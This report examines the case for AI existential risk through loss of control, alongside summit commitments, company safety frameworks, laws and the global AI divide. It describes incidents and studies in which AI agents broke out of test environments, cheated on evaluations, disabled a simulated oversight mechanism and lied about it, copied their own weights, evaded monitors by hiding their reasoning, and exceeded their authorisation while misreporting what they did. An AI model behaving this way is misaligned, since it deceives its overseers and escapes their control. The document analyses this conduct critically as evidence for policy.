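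Bengio and colleagues draw their evidence on misuse largely from real events. Criminals and groups linked to states already use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The researchers could not say whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 had to rely mostly on laboratory studies and theory to assess loss of control. It names three conditions that would have to coincide: a system would have to be able to undermine human control, be inclined to use that ability, and be deployed where it had the opportunity, such as with access to cloud computing or financial systems. In February 2026, the report judged that no system had the necessary abilities. Some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible and others find them implausible, and the report does not take a side.

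In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Panel found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. This contradicts the February assessment less than it seems to, because the two define loss of control differently. The Panel includes any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, while Bengio and colleagues include only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. People did stop the agents at Hugging Face. The Panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

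The two bodies also have separate mandates but are not fully independent of each other. Bengio co-chairs the Panel, and two of its other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that AI poses an existential risk through loss of control has four premises:

1. People can build systems that are more capable than they are at most tasks.
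2. The goals of these systems may differ from the goals that people intended.
3. Such systems would tend to resist correction.
4. People could not undo the result.

The argument concludes only that a catastrophe could happen. It depends on all four premises, so good evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another.

### Can people build systems more capable than themselves?

The evidence that AI models are becoming more capable is strong and has grown quickly. The UN Panel reported in July 2026 that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI models, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. By November, Anthropic reported 74% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. The Panel also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. On a set of AI research tasks,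 agents outperformed human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often at eight-hour tasks. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

But a model that does well on tests may still do real work badly. Test questions are tidier than real work, and the model may have seen some of the answers in training. The Panel lists reliability, long projects and work with physical systems among the remaining weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues think progress could slow if energy or data run short.

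This objection is stronger against a forecast for next year than against the premise, which sets no date. A system also would not need every human skill to escape human control. Programming, planning and research would matter most, and models have improved a great deal at these. A permanent halt in progress would still defeat the premise, but the recent results show no sign of one.

### Would their goals differ from the intended ones?

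Developers train a model on examples and feedback, so they can influence what it learns to pursue but cannot specify it directly. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. In *goal misspecification*, developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead.

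Similar things now happen outside such experiments. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to the problem OpenAI had set them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also caught models cheating in its tests, including one that kept trying to cheat on a task that a set-up error had made impossible to solve.

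A sceptic could attribute most of this to careless testing. Transformer points out that only the Hugging Face case involved a model breaking out; in the other incidents that summer, testers had given the models internet access, by mistake or on purpose. The UN Panel itself calls neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the Hugging Face breach. An agent that cheats in a test may only be pursuing its assigned task too far.

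However, the premise doesn't require malice. The testers wanted an honest attempt at the problem, and the agents tried to get the answers by other means. Better security would have contained them without changing what they were trying to do. The Panel worries more that the way developers now train agents may give them aims that nobody chose, and that agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide it. Even so, cheating in a test is very different from having a stable, long-term aim that conflicts with human interests, and the existential argument depends on something closer to such an aim.

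Test results are also an uncertain guide to real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied six OpenAI models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in comparable real programming sessions, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Much depended on what a model thought the test was for. When it guessed correctly, it succeeded in 61% of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded in 23%. Tests can therefore exaggerate the danger. They can also hide it, since a model that adapts to what it thinks the examiner wants may look safer than it is. (The match between test and real sessions was only approximate, and six models are a small sample.)

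### Would such systems resist correction?

The theoretical case rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that whatever a system's goal is, staying switched on, keeping that goal and having plenty of resources will usually help the system achieve it. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody had given it an instinct for survival. It might also have a reason to appear cooperative until it no longer needed to.

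Researchers have seen simple versions of this in laboratories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

Uuk and colleagues assessed this kind of evidence by reviewing 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control. They judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered it fully and would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence for loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the risk but has serious limitations, not that the risk is unlikely. Six properties, including deception and self-preservation, got the same rating. They rated self-replication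 "speculative" because the only two studies of it had conflicting results.

Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". That rating may already be out of date, since they looked at systems from before mid-2025. In the more recent OpenAI study, models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Uuk and colleagues questioned whether models really know themselves or have only memorised facts about themselves, while recognising a test may only require noticing that something looks artificial.

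None of the 19 studies scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers cannot release a dangerous system to test it. That explanation is reasonable, though a sceptic may distrust a theory whose missing evidence is explained away. It cannot replace the evidence, and the premise remains less certain than the one about capabilities.

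A more direct objection is that the theory describes a system that pursues its goal single-mindedly, whereas developers can train models to accept correction. Current models usually do accept it, and some of the experiments used extreme instructions to push them towards resistance. But developers cannot reliably check whether the training has worked. They cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

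Developers therefore depend on oversight. Typically, a second model reads an agent's actions, and often the reasoning it writes before acting, and can block a harmful step. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could degrade. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported results from AISI's tests of frontier models before release. It found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

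Recent AI models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing down their reasoning, and they are better at leaving things out of that reasoning when told to, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In simulations, they also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Researchers at OpenAI, which developed some of these models, conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though the researchers call their measures imperfect.

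AISI still considers monitoring useful, and its monitors caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. The models left things out of their reasoning because testers had asked them to, and the institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The results are therefore better evidence that models could evade oversight than that they tend to do so.

The UN Panel made a broader point in July, when it wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Bengio went further in a statement that the UN (2026) published with the Panel's report, saying that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. Taken literally, this is a weak claim, because science cannot guarantee that a bridge will never collapse either. But engineers know how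 much weight a bridge can bear and how often similar bridges fail, and nobody has comparable figures for advanced AI agents. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to want such figures, but we can infer little from it about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Could people undo the result?

People have regained control in every known incident so far, but in the cases that Transformer compared, they took at least several days to detect the unwanted behaviour, and sometimes weeks or months. If a system had copied itself to many computers by then, removing it would have been much harder. The evidence that models can do this is limited. The models that researchers tested in 2025 could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. However, Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory study in which a model copied to a new server what it had been led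 to treat as its own weights.

An AI system that escaped onto the internet would still depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, which people run. Defenders could use other AI systems to find it and cut off its resources. Many more steps would have to follow before the escape led to the permanent loss of humanity's future, and most of those steps are supported only by theory.

People who accept the premise reply that this dependence may not last. Companies and governments are giving AI systems access to more machinery and more decisions, and a capable system could wait until it no longer needed human help. Switching AI off could also become too costly for an economy that relied on it, even if it remained technically possible. These concerns are reasonable, but they involve systems and institutions that do not yet exist. Extinction would be irreversible, but whether an AI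 system could cause it, or permanently take power in some other way, is the least certain part of the argument.

### Why nobody can learn from the first failure

Most industries become safer by studying their failures. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and manufacturers change the design. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN Panel, names aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields that learned to manage high risks through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. Learning from failure works for accidents, and even for most catastrophes, because people are left to investigate and try again, but an existential catastrophe would leave either no survivors or no way to recover.

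Precautions against an existential catastrophe have to work the first time, and engineers have to design them without having seen the failure they are meant to prevent. Smaller incidents help only if they resemble the large one. Developers can learn from the Hugging Face breach how to isolate agents during tests, but they can learn much less from it about a system that behaves well as long as people can stop it.

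A small risk also adds up if people keep taking it. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe were one in a thousand each year, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. People could learn from a recoverable disaster how to make another less likely, but they have to lower the risk of an irreversible one before it happens.

Irreversibility makes a given probability of harm matter more, but does not raise that probability. If people took every precaution against every imaginable catastrophe, they would never build anything, and delay also harms people, such as patients who could have had a new drug earlier. Uuk and colleagues think that weak evidence of an irreversible harm justifies sustained investment in better tests, but not short-term alarm or taking resources away from risks with stronger evidence.

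### What probability do experts give?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers on this question, conducted in late 2023 with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. When asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5%. Other respondents got a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely, which suggests that many respondents had no firm number in mind.

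Opinions also varied widely. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, so researchers who worry about the subject may be overrepresented. The 5% median covers disempowerment as well as extinction, though people sometimes call it a "5% chance of extinction".

A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced lower estimates for extinction alone. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 12% and 2%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. A good record on short-term questions may not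 help much in forecasting AI risk. Both groups had thought it unlikely that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but several systems reached that standard in 2025, as the UN Panel notes.

All these answers predate the incidents and monitoring results of 2026, and nobody can check them against past cases. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, shows how such a number can be calculated. It divides the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 5% by 2070, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Assigning 80% to every step would give 26%, and assigning 50% would give less than 2%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore lead to final estimates that differ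 by more than a factor of ten.

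## What existential risk asks of governments and developers

People who put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1% and those who put it at 10% can agree that we should decide beforehand what would be too dangerous, since nobody could correct the decision after an irreversible failure. At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised to set such limits for their own models and to stop if they could not stay within them, and ministers promised to work on common limits.

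### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the summit, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Its core is a procedure in four steps:

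1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and monitor how close the model is to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds.
4. Say in advance what will happen if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, do not develop or deploy the model at all.

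The companies also promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets all this out, before the Paris summit.

The last step matters most for existential risk because it is the only one that can end a project. But the companies kept a lot of discretion over it. Each chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. A company may also change its approach as the science develops, if it publicly explains why.

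### One threshold, from test to decision

OpenAI went through these steps with its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

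In early August, Astra did so well in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Before it had a final answer, the company isolated the testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements.

Further tests used a version of Astra without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while OpenAI's previous flagship had scored 78.5%. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level.

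OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. The public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code, but refuses to write demonstration attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this would also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

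A model can therefore reach the highest level in the framework and still go on sale. The Seoul text allows this if safeguards bring the risk below the threshold, so whether such a model can be released depends almost entirely on how good the safeguards are. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what is sufficient, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI had said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra before release, but it did not need their consent to release it.

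### Who kept the promise

More organisations joined before the Paris summit. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, records what twenty of them had published shortly after the deadline. Eleven had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft. IBM and Samsung had produced more limited documents, and the other seven had published nothing. In a later version of the list, Nvidia is the only one of those seven with a framework.

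A published framework may still leave out much of what a company promised. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked the original sixteen companies against the commitments. Six had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) named Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully met the commitments, even though both appear on METR's list of published frameworks.

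In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C−, xAI a D and Mistral an F. Neither Mistral nor Zhipu (now Z.ai) had published a framework two years after signing. The reviewers complained that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds, so the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also could not work out who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, has the power to stop a release.

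The reviewers were harshest about the promise to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came too close to a danger threshold. Anthropic, for example, now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. A serious argument for this change is that if only the most careful developer stops, the others carry on, and the most capable models end up with people who take fewer precautions. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do.

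Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might have graded more generously. The retreat from the pause pledges is easier to check than the grades, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

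### What the ministers promised, and whether they set thresholds

In paragraph 1.2 of their Seoul statement, ministers recognised that governments should establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, promote credible external evaluation of those that could pose severe risks, and help identify the thresholds at which risks become severe. Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 cover weapons and models that evade oversight. The ministers wanted evaluators to consider what a model could do "without appropriate mitigations", which is how OpenAI tested Astra.

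The ministers promised less on risk thresholds than the companies had. In the text that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces, they stated only an "ambition" to have proposals ready before Paris and did not promise to adopt any. No proposals followed in Paris or New Delhi, so the summit governments have not jointly set a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

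Some governments have set a simpler threshold, based on compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulators often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it, whereas a developer knows beforehand roughly how much compute it will use. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of a whole society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can use this threshold to decide which models to examine closely, but not to settle the harder question the ministers had taken on, which risks are intolerable.

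The American government has intervened without a published threshold. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it, and released the model to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). These cases show that a government can hold back a frontier model because of its capabilities, but a developer cannot plan for a limit it discovers only when the model is finished.

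### The safety institutes and their network

Governments have done more about external evaluation, mainly through their safety institutes. The network of institutes planned in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was a member, although it had not signed the Seoul text on the network.

The institutes had trouble getting access to models at first. Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three had not given the British institute, AISI, this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. AISI has since tested many frontier models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported, for instance, that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised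 attacks in simulations.

The timing of outside testing is still a weakness. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that such testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Testing before release is early enough to address misuse by customers, but it may be too late to address loss of control, because a model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test.

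The institutes have been dropping the word "safety" from their names. Britain chose "security" in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. These missions clearly include misuse, but loss of control fits them less well, although AISI still works on it and produced much of the recent evidence about monitoring.

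### Where promises became law

When the companies signed in Seoul, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Britain had started the summits, but the government it elected in 2024 had still not passed its promised law on frontier AI by mid-2025, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The EU and two American states went ahead with regulation.

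| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models since August 2025) | Providers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; the strictest duties apply only to those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
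| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mostly the same large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

The European Commission also published a code of practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter resembles the Seoul commitments. Signatories define risk tiers for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

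California's law makes a company keep the promises in its own framework but sets few standards for how strict they must be, so a company with lax thresholds can comply easily. Companies also have some reason to promise less, since breaking a promise can now cost them money. An outside audit would help establish whether a company follows its framework. Illinois has introduced an audit requirement in its law SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers welcomed.

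Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. In late 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic presented ideas for legislation on how fast companies develop the most advanced systems, and OpenAI's leaders published their own principles a few hours later, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI did not specify who would enforce its principles or what role governments would play.

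### Red lines, a pause and a ban

Some people want limits that no company can set or move by itself. The mildest version is a list of *red lines*, things that AI systems must never do or that people must never use them for. Unlike a threshold, a red line must not be crossed even with extra safeguards. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The New Delhi declaration, the only one from a summit since then, contains no red lines.

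A pause in development would go further. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading company did. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause, according to the institute's index. But a pause would require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the proposals defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

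Companies can pause training briefly without waiting for their competitors. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any incident.

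Under OpenAI's principles from the end of November, companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise the limit as safety techniques improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

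OpenAI suggests measuring capability with *perplexity*, along with other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. A perplexity limit would be more precise than most current thresholds, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. Such a limit would not yet meet the Seoul requirement that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

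The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all mental work. The Statement on Superintelligence, another Future of Life Institute initiative, called for this ban in October 2025. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such systems safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building them. If the four premises of the existential argument are right, this demand is more reasonable than it first sounds, because it puts the burden of proof on the people taking the risk. Opponents reply that a ban would delay medical and scientific benefits for everyone, possibly for decades, because of a danger of unknown size.

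A pause or a ban would also need enforcement. Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need regulators' approval before starting the largest training runs, and only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this is feasible because perhaps five to ten companies matter, and many steps in making the chips depend on one to three manufacturers. The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing huge amounts of compute. If developers found a way to train them with far less compute, or on many small scattered computers, inspectors would no longer know where to find the training runs.

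### GPT-6.1 Astra: do internal standards bind?

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model finished difficult tasks better than its predecessor, but it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

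OpenAI gave up a planned launch a day before its annual developer conference, which is good evidence that an internal standard can change what a company does. Large developers rarely shelve a model for safety reasons, and the decision is hard to explain if safety frameworks are purely public relations, as some sceptics think.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that the Seoul commitments bind anyone. None of the reports connects the decision to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had released an earlier model that reached its highest published threshold, but it held back Astra because of a "bar" that outsiders cannot inspect. The company also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, especially after a summer of security incidents. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug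 on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, so the decision delayed a product more than it ended the research.

A harder test would be a model that customers wanted, that a competitor was about to match, and that failed only on a risk users would never notice. OpenAI's leaders could still stop such a model, but the framework also lets them overrule their safety advisers and release it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers think the framework leaves room to relax requirements if competitors do not follow similar ones.

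### Voluntary, self-graded and costly?

The Seoul commitments are voluntary, a common criticism that the weakened pause pledges support. But the commitments also gave lawmakers something to build on. California could require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks partly because several companies already had them. Detailed rules would have been much harder to write in 2024, when few people had experience testing for these risks.

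A more serious problem is that companies choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Outside evaluators only partly reduce this problem, because they depend on the companies for access and sometimes for payment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no genuinely independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine companies. Their own index relies mostly on what companies publish, which they had to assume was true. Audits required by law would be better, provided the auditors can see the models and their next contract does not depend on a favourable result.

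Critics also worry that safety rules will burden small firms and entrench large ones, as JD Vance argued in Paris. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told Axios that it was risky to let "a handful of companies" decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Belfield replies that very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on training. California's revenue threshold protects small firms more directly.

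That answer works as long as dangerous capabilities remain expensive to develop. If a firm with modest revenue could train a model as capable as Astra, California's strictest duties would not apply to it. Lawmakers would then have to choose between regulating many more companies and leaving some dangerous models outside the rules.

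## Inequality between countries: access, capacity and influence

A few governments write most of the rules for frontier developers, and the developers write the rest. Most other countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Their governments are more likely to worry that their people will benefit little from AI, or that the country will come to depend on foreign companies it cannot influence.

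The *AI divide* is the gap between countries in access to AI, in the capacity to build and adapt it, and in influence over its rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers a definition based on access alone too narrow, and also looks at data centres, skilled people, and officials who understand the technology well enough to regulate it. The word "democratisation", popular in New Delhi, is also ambiguous. According to the Global Solutions Initiative (2024), it can refer to the use of AI, its development, the profits from it or its governance.

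### A country where everyone has a chatbot

If every adult in a country used a free chatbot from a foreign company, that country would have closed the divide by the simpler definition. It would be ahead of the United Arab Emirates, where more than 70% of working-age people use AI, the highest share in the world.

People in a country that relies on a foreign company's chatbot are probably better off with it than without it. But the company could start charging, stop supporting the local language or leave, and nobody in the country could keep the service running. The company's home government could also step in, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a decision in which users abroad had no say.

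The chatbot might also be less safe in the country. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not match local kinds of misuse. For instance, a scam in East Africa might use a local language and a mobile payment system that the developer never thought to test.

The Panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye that suggests how much adapting AI can matter. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints and led them through the steps, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot improved practice results by 48% and the guided version by 127%. In a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, and the guided version reduced this harm. Local programmers and teachers could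 build such a tutor on top of a foreign model. They would need skills and reliable access to the model, but adapting it would cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build a model.

Most countries depend on foreign suppliers for aircraft and many medicines, and few people call that an injustice. Regulators can test an imported medicine, and an airline can compare several manufacturers' safety records, but few governments can test a frontier model. The Panel thinks that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up, which leaves many rich countries less able to assess foreign models than their wealth suggests.

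### Compute per person

In 2025, according to the Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together. China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%. We can divide these shares by current populations to see how much there is per person:

| | Share of compute | Population | Percentage points per billion people | Relative to all other countries |
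|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 0.35 billion | 214 | about 140 |
| China | 15% | 1.41 billion | 10.6 | about 7 |
| All other countries | 10% | 6.5 billion | 1.5 | 1 |

The United States therefore has roughly 140 times as much of this compute per person as the countries outside the US and China, and 20 times as much as China. The gap with the poorest countries is even larger, because the last row includes Japan, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. However, the figures cover only large clusters that researchers know about. They leave out thousands of smaller machines and any clusters that companies or armies keep secret.

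The calculation shows which governments have control over data centres, since a government can tax those on its territory, inspect them, or forbid their owners to serve customers in another country. It does not show who uses the services, because someone in Nairobi can send a request to a data centre in Virginia as easily as someone in New York can. The United States has three quarters of the compute, but only 33.0% of its working-age population used AI in the second quarter of 2026, ranking it 21st, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

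Models are a little less concentrated than chips. The Panel counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. China thus produced a third of the notable models with 15% of the known compute. The exact numbers are uncertain because they depend on a judgement about which models are notable, but the rest of the world would trail both countries under any reasonable definition. Private companies developed 91% of these models, so most governments would have to negotiate with firms as well as with the American or Chinese government.

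A country can also have influence without leading AI models or much compute. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips. The American companies that dominate AI depend on both. The Panel reports that in several such steps of chip production, a single provider has 80% or more of the world market.

### Who has a say

The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. That is about three fifths of the UN's members. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

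How many countries take part in the major AI discussions depends on which discussions one considers major. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists Bolivia, the Gambia, Mozambique and Suriname among the endorsers, and the UN's new Global Dialogue is open to every member state. But endorsing a finished text gives a government little influence over the rules. A delegation also needs people who can judge what a model can do, or it has to rely on the developers' claims.

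Smaller obstacles, such as scheduling, also limit participation. According to Brookings, former White House science official Alondra Nelson pointed out that the New Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept important participants from attending in person.

### Is the gap in use growing?

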